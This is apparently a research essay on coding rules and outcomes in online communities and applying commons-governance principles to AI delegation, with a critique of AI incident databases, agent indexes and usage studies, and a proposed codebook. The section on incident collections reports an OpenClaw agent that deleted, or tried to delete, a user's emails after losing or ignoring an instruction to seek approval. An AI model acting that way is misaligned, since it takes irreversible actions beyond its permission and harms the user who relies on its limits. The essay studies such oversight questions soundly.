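| Undecided after release | Too few releases, or too close together, but one within the past year | 12,052 (7%) |

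To test the rules, they tried to check 300 of the projects in their 2006 data by hand. Of the 280 they could still check, the rules had misclassified 18, or 6.4 per cent. The rules had classified all 18 as abandoned although developers were still active.

The bigger problem is that a project, once classed as a success, stays one permanently. A project that made three releases in 2002 and lost its last developer in 2003 would still count as a success in 2009. The class therefore identifies projects that once got going, although Schweik and English wanted to explain "ongoing collaborative success". The hand check would not have caught this if it used the same definition. Requiring a recent release would have helped, but it would also have counted against programs that were simply finished.

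### Which institutions made a difference

SourceForge's records contained little about how people ran their projects, so Schweik and English invited the administrators of 50,000 projects to take a survey. They received 1,403 usable replies, a response rate of under 3 per cent. Projects with clear goals and hard-working leaders were more successful both before and after their first release. After that release, successful projects were also more likely to have funding, small tasks ready for volunteers, and active users.

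Schweik and English's statistical model correctly sorted 71 per cent of projects before the first release and 90 per cent after it. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the strongest predictor was the number of downloads, and a project needed more than ten downloads to count as a success. The next strongest was the number of reports in the project's bug tracker, which accumulate for as long as people use a program. Schweik and English argue that a large user community helps cause success. That is plausible, but we can't tell from totals counted at the end whether the users or the success came first.

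Several factors they had expected to matter, including trust among developers and social and cultural differences within the team, did not distinguish successful projects from abandoned ones. Trust was high in most projects, so it varied little in the survey.

Successful and unsuccessful projects also didn't differ in how democratic they were. Most projects of both kinds had a "benevolent dictator", a leader who made the major decisions. This is weak evidence against design principle 3, that most users can help change the rules, because most teams had only one to three people and there was hardly anyone to leave out. An unhappy programmer can also copy the code and start a rival project, an option that farmers who share an irrigation canal don't have. Among successful projects, the larger ones had somewhat more formal rules.

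Some programmers did not realise they had rules. The software that stored their code also controlled who could change it, so nobody had to announce or enforce those rules. A researcher who coded a project from its documents alone would have missed them.

### Reading rules from Minecraft servers

*Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (Frey and Sumner, 2018) takes its data on rules from the software of Minecraft servers. Minecraft is a video game in which players build things in a shared virtual world, often on a server that an amateur runs and pays for. Each extra player uses memory and bandwidth, and a vandal can wreck other people's buildings or slow the game for everyone by starting enormous fires.

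A new server has almost no rules. Its administrator adds rules by installing plugins, small programs that change what players can do. Lockette gives players private storage so that others can't steal from them. LogBlock keeps a public history of everything in the world, which makes monitoring easier. OpenInv lets the administrator secretly search players' belongings.

Frey and Sumner treated each plugin that helped manage a resource as a rule. They sorted the rules into four types, for communication, information, exchange and administrators' powers, using categories that the plugins' programmers had chosen. They also recorded whether each rule dealt with bad behaviour, computing resources or in-game goods. This method is much faster than having three people read an ethnography, but it depends on thousands of programmers having labelled their plugins sensibly.

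An installed plugin is closer to a rule in use than a written policy is, because software like Lockette enforces itself. But OpenInv's presence on a server doesn't show whether the administrator ever searches anyone.

The researchers defined success as the size of a server's core group, the players who returned at least once a week for four weeks in a row. They compared this with the maximum number of players the administrator allowed at once, so four regulars counted as a better result on a server for four than on a server for a hundred. Most servers did badly. The median core group was one person, and fewer than 5 per cent of administrators attracted more than four.

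Having more rules was more strongly associated with a larger core group on servers meant for more players. In the fullest model, each doubling of the intended size added about three percentage points to the gain in core group size associated with one more rule. Rules about computing resources followed the same pattern. This fits the view in commons research that larger groups need more elaborate institutions.

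Frey and Sumner's results don't support their further conclusion that communities benefit from a strong administrator. Servers meant for more players had more plugins that strengthened the administrator, but these plugins had no significant association with the size of the core group, even on large servers. The study therefore shows what administrators of large servers install, but not whether players like it.

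It is also unclear whether rules made the servers popular. A popular server attracts vandals, and its administrator may install plugins in response. Frey and Sumner acknowledge this possibility but think a server could not keep a large core group without first solving its resource problems. They queried the servers several times a day for two years and could have checked which came first, but they used only each server's most successful month and left changes over time to later work.

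### Rules about AI on Reddit

Each Reddit community, or subreddit, has volunteer moderators who write its rules. For *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected these rules in July 2023 and November 2024. Among the 227,737 English-language subreddits present both times, the number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808. The later figure is only 1.2 per cent of these subreddits, but most of them published no rules. Among those that did, the share with an AI rule rose from 2.0 to 3.9 per cent.

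The researchers built their categories by hand from samples of the rules, then had a language model apply them to all 4,458 AI rules in the full 2024 collection. A rule could fit more than one category. About 55 per cent of the rules banned AI content outright, 24 per cent banned it with exceptions and 18 per cent required people to disclose it. Moderators' most common reasons were low quality, inauthenticity and lack of effort.

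Lloyd and colleagues coded communities' rules but not how the communities fared, so their data can't show which rules work. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics*, a study of 57 art subreddits, 24 of which banned AI images, hints at how hard that would be to establish.

According to *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024), those 24 subreddits had 4,458 posts whose authors said that AI had made the image, compared with 1,540 in the 33 subreddits whose rules did not mention AI. The bans may have failed, but moderators may also have introduced them because users were already posting many AI images. Larger subreddits, which presumably get more posts of every kind, are also more likely to have AI rules.

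### Parsing a rule with the institutional grammar

If researchers only count rules, a ban and a disclosure requirement each count as one. The institutional grammar, which Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced in 1995, breaks a rule into parts that researchers can compare: who it applies to, what they may, must or must not do, under which conditions, and what the penalty is for breaking it. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) adds a separate part for the object of the action.

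One of the rules that Lloyd and colleagues published, in shortened form, comes from r/NFT, a subreddit about digital collectibles. It prohibits content that is "fully generated by AI" and that nobody has modified in any way, and threatens a ban. It can be parsed like this:

| Part | Question | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who? | Anyone who posts (implied) |
| Deontic | May, must or must not? | Must not |
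| Aim | Do what? | Post |
| Object | To what? | Content that AI made entirely and nobody modified |
| Context | When and where? | On r/NFT, at any time |
| Or else | What happens otherwise? | A ban from the community |

Parsing the rule reveals a loophole, because someone who crops an AI image has modified it and may be free to post it. The "or else" is also a rule in itself, under which someone, presumably a moderator, bans the poster. The rule alone doesn't show whether sanctions are graduated.

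*IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for this kind of coding, requires only an actor, an action and a context in each statement. Crawford and Ostrom called a statement without an "or else" a norm, and used "rule" only for statements with one.

The grammar also separates rules that a simple count would group together. According to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), r/aianimeart requires every submission to be AI-generated. This rule has the same actor and action as the one on r/NFT, but it requires what many other subreddits forbid.

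Wikipedia shows how the grammar can record change. Simon Willison (2025) quotes a guideline of 24 November 2025 advising that editors "should not" use language models to write new articles from scratch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that editors adopted a stricter version on 20 March 2026, after complaints about AI text had begun to overwhelm them. The deontic changed from "should not" to "prohibited", and the object widened from new articles to any article text. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists the new version's exceptions as translation and basic copyedits to an editor's own writing, after human review. A coder could enter the two versions as separate snapshots with exact dates. The quoted passages contain no "or else", because Wikipedia's penalties are in other policies.

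Parsing every sentence takes a long time. *Governance in Practice* (2026), a study of roles in open-source projects, reduces the grammar to four headings: scope, privileges, obligations, and the criteria for promotion and demotion. This makes large comparisons practical, but none of the headings covers penalties in general, so anyone testing graduated sanctions would need to add one that does.

### Complete records and missing people

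Digital records include many failures that nobody would have written up. On SourceForge, 69 per cent of the projects in the 2009 data were abandoned. But datasets described as whole populations are often incomplete. Frey and Sumner started with 376,576 server addresses and analysed 5,216, or 1.4 per cent, partly because only about one server in ten reported its plugins. SourceForge regularly deletes inactive projects, and 18 of the 300 that Schweik and English checked by hand were already gone.

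Exact dates are a bigger advantage over field studies. Lloyd and colleagues suggest comparing similar subreddits that chose different rules. Researchers could follow each pair from before the rules diverged, which would at least rule out that the outcome came before the difference in rules.

Unwritten rules are harder to recover. Subreddits for social support have relatively few AI rules, perhaps because their members already agree and have never needed to write them down. Many Minecraft players know one another offline, so a child who wrecks a friend's castle may face complaints at school. Frey and Sumner expect offline ties to be more common on small servers, which could explain why those servers have fewer plugins.

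Logs also show when people left, but not why. A Minecraft player who stops visiting may be angry with the administrator or busy with exams. Schweik and English could at least send a survey, but people who had given up on a project had little reason to answer it.

A project's purpose can be just as hard to tell from its log. Some SourceForge projects were students' homework, never meant to last, and the rules would classify many of them as abandoned. Logs of AI delegation will have a similar gap. When a programmer approves an AI system's change, the log records her name and the time, but not whether she read the code or just clicked "approve" to clear her queue. Researchers would have to ask her, or plant a few obvious mistakes with the team's consent and count how many are approved.

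## What existing AI datasets record

Researchers coding AI delegation could start with existing datasets instead of raw logs. Other teams have already coded news reports of AI failures, companies' product documents and private conversations with a chatbot, and governments publish lists of the AI systems they use. Nobody built these collections to test Ostrom's principles, but some of their fields record information relevant to them, such as who approves an AI system's actions and who gets hurt when it goes wrong.

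### Incident collections

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent got out of control in the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta. Two public collections have an entry for the event. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, which belongs to a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Language models fill in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* from news coverage, on behalf of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries. The entries are the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), and they differ on most of the points a coder would care about:

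| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the emails | The agent tried to delete them | The agent deleted hundreds |
| Why | It lost the instruction to seek approval when it condensed its earlier context | It ignored a safety rule |
| Who suffered | Yue, OpenClaw users, email account holders, users of AI agents | Workers, business |
| Who wrote the entry | A human editor | A language model |

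The OECD's classification of the event depends on the first difference. The OECD defines an "incident" as an event that caused actual harm and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly cause harm. If the agent only tried to delete the emails, the event should be listed as a hazard, but the OECD's monitor lists it as an incident. The AI Incident Database also accepts near harms, so the event belongs there either way. Its entry is based on a single news report, and the headline's phrase "email-deletion nightmare" doesn't make clear whether the emails were deleted.

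The second difference would affect the lesson drawn from the case. Stricter instructions won't help much if an agent ignores a rule, but if it loses the rule partway through a long job, its user could keep the rule somewhere the agent can't drop it, such as a setting that blocks deletion.

The unit in the AI Incident Database is the event. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors either open a new incident for it or attach it to an existing one. For each incident, they record the alleged developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed or nearly harmed parties, the systems involved, the date and a short description. Yue's entry lists her as both a deployer and a harmed party.

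*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents. In mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the database's front page was number 1828. That number is an identifier rather than a count, but the collection has clearly grown a great deal.

The database's growth is a poor measure of how often AI does harm. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press for what foreign media had missed. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

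Most of the 148 are also of little use for studying delegation. Scams and impersonation account for 27 and political influence operations for 25. Only 11 are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Another 19 involve errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records. Many of these are delegation in the ordinary sense, as when a lawyer has an AI system draft a brief and files it with invented citations.

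The best reliability check on the database came from an outside group, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which coded nearly 300 of the incidents for harm between June 2022 and June 2024. Two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and the team rechecked a random selection before publication. CSET has since stopped, so newer incidents don't have this check. The MIT AI Risk Repository also classifies the database's incidents. It rates severity across ten types of harm and gives a confidence level for each classification.

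The OECD's monitor is far larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how events are selected and coded. A news service groups articles about the same event, and a small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then article by article. If it classifies the articles differently, the event gets the most common class. Another model reads up to three of the articles and fills in the title, summary, country, harm type, affected groups and other fields.

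The vote among articles catches some inconsistencies, but not a mistake that every newspaper copied from the same source. The OECD does not independently verify the information. It also creates duplicates, because it collects articles for only four days after an event and is likely to enter later ones as a separate event. The rate of new entries is unclear, since the same page gives both about 10 and about 30 a day.

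Hazards inflate the total further. Of the ten newest entries in early December 2026, seven were hazards, and five of those were warnings from public figures or government agencies. One recorded Elon Musk's opinion that AI could lead to human extinction and listed the harm type as "Physical (death)". That entry involves no AI system to which anyone delegated anything. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data more safely, to track how press attention moves among 14 themes.

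Merging the two collections would not be easy either. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out that incident databases differ in structure and detail and have no common categories. The Yue entries suggest that even with common categories, editors and language models would still disagree about the facts.

### An inventory of AI agents

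In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued products, whereas incident collections start from something that went wrong. They found 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available, usable for general tasks without programming skills, able to act with little supervision, and either popular or made by an important company. The index uses 45 fields to describe each product as it stood at the end of 2025.

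Seven of the researchers filled in the fields. Each coded certain categories for all 30 agents, so one person applied the same standard for "approval requirements" throughout. This also reduces the risk that a coder's good impression of a product in one category influences how they code the others, which is harder to avoid when one coder reads a whole case.

A second annotator reviewed every value, and the team had to discuss 37 discrepancies in 1,350 fields, or 2.7 per cent. This result can't be fairly compared with the much lower agreement among the Arizona coders. As Staufer and colleagues describe the process, the second annotator reviewed an existing annotation, and accepting a reasonable answer is easier than reaching the same one independently. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

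The index describes autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and only an observer at level 5. Most products cover a range of levels. Ordinary chat assistants are usually at levels 1 to 3, while agents that operate a web browser reach 4 or 5. With two of the five browser agents, users can't easily step in once the agent has started.

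Several other fields come close to Ostrom's principles on monitoring and sanctions:

| Control | What Staufer and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Approval | Three programming tools ask before sensitive steps such as changing files; four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
| Live oversight | Five agents have a mode for watching critical actions as they happen |
| Record of actions | Ten agents show a detailed trace, and six only a summary of their reasoning |
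| Stopping | Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop; four that run on their own have none |

These are only opportunities for control. For example, a detailed trace lets a user check what the agent did, but people at the firm might never open it. The team read public documents and tried some interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved.

In the index, HubSpot Breeze, a service for automating business tasks, is at levels 1 to 3 while someone is setting up an agent and at level 5 once the agent is running and reacts to events such as a change in a customer's record. Actions require approval by default, but the firm using Breeze can turn this off, and agents that start automatically can run without it. One firm could therefore require approval while another does not, and the index would have one entry for both.

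The index is a good model for handling missing information. "None found" means the annotators found nothing public, "None" means they confirmed the feature is absent, and "Not applicable" means the question doesn't fit the product. Commons coders had a lot of trouble with the same distinction, between a blank and a 0.

Of the 1,350 entries, 227 are blank. The eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact account for 240 of the entries and 135 of the blanks. In these fields, 66 per cent of entries are blank for business automation platforms, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat products. Only Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has information in all eight. For 25 of the 30 products, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests.

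Even a simple count in such a project can contain errors. Staufer and colleagues list four products with a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) for the agent itself in their main findings, but mention only two in their case study of ChatGPT Agent.

### Government registers

Public registers have fields for some of the information that product documents leave out. Federal agencies in the United States publish inventories of their AI uses, and British public bodies publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each entry covers one use or tool in one organisation, which is closer to the unit we need than a product sold to thousands of customers. The British template has headings for how staff review the tool's decisions and how members of the public can appeal, which correspond fairly well to monitoring and conflict resolution.

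But the body that uses the system fills in the record, and it mostly describes rules in form, meaning the rules as written. A council could truthfully report that an officer reviews every benefit claim the system rejects, even if she has no time to read them. To see how the review works in practice, researchers would need to know how many decisions officers overturned and how many appeals succeeded.

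### Usage records from Anthropic

A developer can see how people use its product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the interface other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. The units are mostly turns and sessions. A turn lasts until the agent stops or someone interrupts it, and a session can contain many turns.

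One measure Anthropic tracked was how long Claude Code works before it hands control back. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This percentile is useful for finding the most ambitious uses, but it doesn't measure the typical turn, which could have become shorter over the same months.

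Another measure was how often users let the agent run without approving anything by hand, which rose with the age of the account. This is a rule in use, taken from behaviour rather than from a policy document, and it would be very expensive to collect by interview. The measure doesn't show why people stop checking. They may have learned which tasks are safe to leave alone, or they may be tired of giving approvals. People who dislike the tool also tend to give it up, so the older accounts probably belong to those who trusted it more from the start.

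Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company takes this as a sign that people could safely delegate more than they do. That may be right for Anthropic's engineers, who know the tool unusually well. But better models would raise the success rate whatever people did, and the two figures may not describe the same sessions, since the success rate is for the hardest tasks and the intervention figure is an average per session. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026.

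In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, dated between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for signs that a person might come away with false beliefs (reality distortion), with value judgements that were not really their own (value judgement distortion), or having acted against their own values (action distortion). They mainly measured the potential for each distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what the person values or does next.

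The scale for action distortion potential is close to a coding scheme for delegation. These are its levels, in shortened form:

| Level | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps clarify goals, or does only low-stakes or technical tasks |
| Mild | The user asks for input on minor decisions but keeps authority |
| Moderate | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions |
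| Severe | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, removed conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the rest and summarised the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar summaries. The published clusters are the closest thing to an entry, because nobody outside Anthropic can read the conversations. In one cluster, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The AI wrote each message and advised when to send it ("wait 3-4 hours"), and the users appeared to send them with little or no change.

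Severe cases were rare. Here are three of the rates, with the number of conversations they imply in a sample of 1.5 million:

| What the classifier found | Rate | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | About 1,140 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | About 720 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | About 270 |

Signs of actual distortion included users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of conversations on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

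Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual distortion a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The screening step also lost over 10 per cent of the conversations it should have kept. But the true rate could also be lower, because false alarms matter when something is this rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one conversation in 2,000, the errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about what the researchers found for reality distortion.

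The check against human judgement does not rule this out. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that is an easy test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would pass if fewer than 5 per cent of the test conversations were severe, because "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe". Exact agreement or Krippendorff's alpha would be a better guide to how far to trust the ratings.

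Both studies of Claude come from Anthropic, the company that makes it, although *Who's in Charge?* lists two people from elsewhere among its first four authors. Anthropic chose what to measure, and its own models rated the conversations. Some of the results are unflattering. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and such conversations seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the increase could reflect a change in who sends feedback. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification prompts, so another company could apply them to its own product, but outsiders can't recheck the conversations behind the rates.

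The larger limit for our purposes is that privacy rules restricted this study to examining transcripts individually. A loss that builds up across many users, such as the journal reviewers' time, would not appear in any of them.

### Rules and outcomes for the same case

To test whether a rule works, researchers need to know both the rule and the result in the same case. The table shows how far each collection gets:

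| Dataset | Delegated task | Rules | Monitoring | Appeal | People affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | In the description | Sometimes, in the description | Sometimes, in the description | No | Named parties or groups | Harm or near harm |
| OECD monitor | Broad category | No | No | No | Broad groups | Harm type |
| AI Agent Index | Advertised uses | Controls built into the product | Features for it | No | No | Known security incidents |
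| Government registers | Yes | In part | Staff review | Yes | In part | Expected benefits |
| Anthropic's autonomy study | Area of work | Whether users approve actions | Interventions | No | No | Success rate for its own staff |
| Sharma and colleagues | Topic of conversation | No | No | No | The user only | Signs of distortion or regret |

Of these datasets, only the AI Agent Index links rules to outcomes, and only in a limited way. Incident reports cover failures, and registers cover intentions. The Index covers both the built-in controls and any known security incidents for each product, so we can try a comparison. Eight of the 30 products had known incidents or reported security concerns. None of those eight is among the four that run on their own without a documented way to stop them.

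This result could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that products are safer without a stop button. If the eight products with incidents were a random draw from the 30, the four without a stop button would all have no incidents about 27 per cent of the time. The eight also include ChatGPT, Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which security researchers have far more reason to attack than a less familiar product, so whether a product has a known incident depends partly on how famous it is.

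Sharma and colleagues also link how people delegate to what results within single conversations, which the incident collections cannot do. Where there was at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common if the user treated the AI as an authority or was strongly attached to it. However, this link does not involve any rules made by a group.

The description in the AI Incident Database's Yue entry also includes a rule and an outcome. But the database only covers cases of harm or near harm. For each agent that ignored an instruction to ask first, thousands may have obeyed one, and the database leaves those cases out. Without them, researchers can't tell whether the instruction helps.

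A researcher might try to combine collections, taking the rules from one and the outcomes from another. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a system that does something similar. Trustible, which sells AI governance software, has a language model write a short statement of the intended use for each incident and for each system in a client's inventory. Software then pairs the most similar statements. A firm that uses an AI system to suggest code could learn that a different system had suggested unlicensed code elsewhere.

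This is a useful warning to the firm, but it pairs one organisation's rules with another's accident. To learn about both the rules and the accident in the same case, researchers would have to ask the organisation itself. Kornilova and colleagues note that firms often keep much of their AI documentation confidential for competitive, legal or security reasons, so some will refuse.

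## A codebook for AI delegation: the unit, the tables and the variables

No existing AI collection has both the rules and the results for many groups. Researchers could use the codebook proposed here to collect both. It uses material from the commons databases where possible. Nobody has yet coded cases with it.

### The delegation arrangement

The proposed unit is the delegation arrangement, which consists of one group, one class of tasks or decisions that the group hands to AI systems, and one set of rules, over one dated period. The examples here are an invented travel firm, an invented public agency and a real online community, LLVM. LLVM is an open-source project that makes software for building compilers (programs that turn code into instructions a computer can run). The details about LLVM come from its *AI Tool Use Policy*.

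| | Travel firm | Benefits office | LLVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Customer service staff | Officers who assess claims | Contributors |
| Tasks | Answering emails and refunding up to £50 | Sorting claims into "pay" and "refuse" | Writing code, text and comments for the project |
| Rules | Nobody approves refunds under £50 | An officer must read every refusal | Contributors must review AI output before they ask others to |
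| Period | From March 2026 | The whole of 2025 | From the policy's adoption |

The AI system can't be the unit. Suppose the travel firm's accounts team uses the same system to draft monthly reports, and a manager reads each report before it goes out. The firm then has one system and two arrangements. At LLVM, contributors may use whatever tools they like, so one arrangement covers many systems.

Tasks belong to the same class if the same people may delegate them under the same rules. LLVM makes one exception to its policy, for a bot that uses language models to help maintain some of the project's build files. The project council approved the bot separately, so the bot needs its own arrangement. LLVM also forbids using AI on simple issues that it reserves for newcomers to learn from. Coders would record that ban as a limit on the tasks the rules cover, not as another arrangement. SESMAD's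 manual similarly recommends splitting cases into many interactions with few components rather than a few complicated ones.

The benefits office raises a different problem because claimants delegate nothing to an AI system, but a wrong refusal costs them money. In the definition, "group" means the people who delegate, and coders would separately record the people affected by the results. On a village canal these are mostly the same people, so commons researchers rarely had to distinguish them.

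### When one case becomes two

If a different group takes over, or the group hands over a different class of tasks, coders enter a new arrangement. If the group and the tasks stay the same, coders start a new snapshot when either of two things happens:

- a change in the rules alters the value of at least one variable
- the group moves to a model with a different name or supplier

Each snapshot has its own rules and dates, so it meets the definition on its own. Linking the snapshots of one arrangement to a single record stops analysts from counting them as independent cases. SESMAD (2014) split the Rhine case into two snapshots, 1976–1986 and 1986–2000.

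Suppliers can also update a model without renaming it. Coders should note the date of any update they know about but keep the same snapshot. If each update started a new snapshot, an arrangement could have a new one every few weeks, which is too little time for any outcome to show.

Coders should never start a new snapshot because the results changed. If they split a project's history at the point where its errors rose sharply, they would get one clear success and one clear failure, and any rule that happened to change around then would look important.

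Coders sometimes have to infer when a rule took effect. Kleckner (2026), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, was still answering comments on LLVM's policy on 13 January 2026, so the snapshot under that policy has to start later. Coders can also mistake a draft for the adopted rule. Under a draft in the discussion thread *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, maintainers, the people who look after the project, would send a standard reply to anyone whose contribution wasted their time and then stop engaging. Under the adopted policy, they ask for changes first, so a coder who relied on the draft would record a harsher response than the project adopted.

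### Cases without a commons

Ostrom's principles describe how people avoid ruining a resource they share, but much AI delegation involves no such resource. A woman who has an AI system summarise her private diary takes nothing from anyone. Two colleagues can ask the same system the same question without either leaving less for the other. It is not obvious why principles for managing resources such as fisheries should apply to either case.

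People can share something scarce even when what they are making is not scarce. Garrido-Merchán takes this point from Hess and Ostrom, noting that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but the labour of documenting, hosting and maintaining it is limited. LLVM's policy on AI tools applies similar reasoning to code. It says that these tools shift effort from the person who writes a change to the person who reviews it, and that a change should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. It calls contributions that fail this test "extractive".

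Coders would therefore begin with a screening question: does the delegation use up or damage a shared good that it is hard to keep people away from? They would answer it in three parts:

| Possible shared good | Do several people rely on it? | Can delegation leave others with less of it, or a worse version? | Is it hard to keep people away? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM maintainers' time | Yes | Yes, less | Yes | Pass |
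| Benefits office's time for appeals | Yes | Yes, less | Yes, claimants have a right to appeal | Pass |
| Accuracy of an encyclopedia that anyone can edit | Yes | Yes, worse | Yes | Pass |
| Travel firm's refund budget | Yes | Yes, less | No, a manager can block refunds | Fail |
| A private diary | No | – | – | Fail |

"Hard" means possible but costly, as in the definition of a common-pool resource in the manual that accompanies *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons*. LLVM could turn newcomers away, but it relies on them to become its next maintainers.

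The encyclopedia is a borderline case. It isn't a common-pool resource in the strict sense, because reading an article doesn't use it up, but one person who adds false AI-generated text makes the encyclopedia worse for every reader. Coders should record whether people can use up a shared good or only spoil it, so that analysts can check whether their results depend on the borderline cases.

To pass a case through the screen, coders should have to name the good and the people who share it, and quote a passage that shows how the delegation could reduce it. Otherwise they could pass any case by naming a vague good such as "public trust". They should also finish the screen before they read about outcomes, because knowing about a disaster makes it tempting to find something that people lost.

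Cases that fail the screen should stay in the database, as a comparison group. Suppose researchers code 80 arrangements, half of them with a shared good, and ask whether it helps if affected people can change the rules. These results are invented:

| | Good outcomes where people can change the rules | Good outcomes where they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Shared good | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| No shared good | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

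The gap is 45 percentage points with a shared good and 5 without one, as we would expect from commons theory. If the gaps were about equal, letting people change the rules might simply be good management. *From Firms to Computation* gives a reason to expect roughly equal gaps, because it treats the principles as restraints on destructive competition within any group. A database with only the top row couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

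The comparison needs many cases, though. Even in this example, a difference between the gaps as large as 40 points would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. Analysts would also need an outcome they can code in both halves of the sample, such as whether people can still correct the AI system's decisions. Arrangements without a shared good may tend to have lower stakes, so analysts should compare cases where mistakes are about equally easy to undo.

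The diary would be a poor choice even for the comparison group. Only one person is involved, and she makes all the rules and answers to herself, so most of the principles are either trivially present or meaningless. Groups like the travel firm's staff would be much more informative.

### Seven linked tables

The proposed database has seven main tables, joined by linking tables as in SESMAD:

| Table | What each row holds | Example from LLVM |
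|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | One group and one class of tasks | Contributors' use of AI in their contributions |
| People | A group and its role: it delegates, checks, makes rules or lives with the results | Maintainers, who review contributions |
| AI system | A product, its model and its supplier | Any tool that a contributor chooses |
| Shared good | Something people can lose, with the answers to the screening question | Maintainers' time |
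| Rule | One rule, its dates, and whether people or software enforce it | Contributors must label substantial AI content |
| Snapshot | One period of one arrangement | The period since the policy's adoption |
| Source | A document, log or interview, and its author's stake in the case | The policy |

The shared good has its own table, so several arrangements can link to the same good. If three software projects rely on the same few volunteers, analysts can see that the projects are not independent cases, which would be hard to spot in a single spreadsheet.

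The rule table records whether software enforces each rule, because a software setting can be stricter than any written policy. Garrido-Merchán argues that technical limits, such as limits on who can obtain a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), deserve the same attention as the rules people follow. If the benefits office's software can't send a refusal until an officer has opened the claim, coders can be fairly sure that officers open the claims that are refused, but not that they read them.

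Coded values go in a linking table too, with the coder's name and the source and passage behind each value. Coders should attach anything that might change to the snapshot rather than to the people or the AI system, so that the record can show the change. The software should reject values that the codebook doesn't permit. SESMAD's data entry guide warns that the site does not check the values users enter when they describe a theory, and asks users to check these themselves.

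### The delegation variables

Commons codebooks have no questions about how much authority people give a machine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists many features of a delegated task, including how complex it is, how easily people can verify the result and whether they can undo it. It describes these features but does not give coders fixed values to choose from. This proposal keeps the list to seven variables:

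| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Type of decision | Producing text or code; ranking people or things; granting or refusing something; spending money; changing records or running systems |
| Authority granted | Suggests only; acts after a person approves; acts unless a person objects; acts without asking |
| Reversibility | People can undo the effects cheaply; only partly or at high cost; not at all |
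| Speed (time from output to effect) | Under a minute; under an hour; under a day; a day or more |
| Share of cases reviewed by people | A percentage, or a band if the source gives no number |
| Common supplier (share of the work that runs on the most-used supplier's models) | All; more than half; half or less |
| Ease of exit (time the group would need to stop using AI for these tasks) | A day; a month; longer; no realistic way back |

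Reversibility depends on what the system does with its output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, although the text may be identical. Coders should record the least reversible action that the system is allowed to take without approval.

A common supplier matters because one bad update can affect everyone who depends on that supplier at once. If twenty offices all use the same faulty model, thousands of people may appeal in the same week, whereas appeals against the offices' separate mistakes would be spread over the year.

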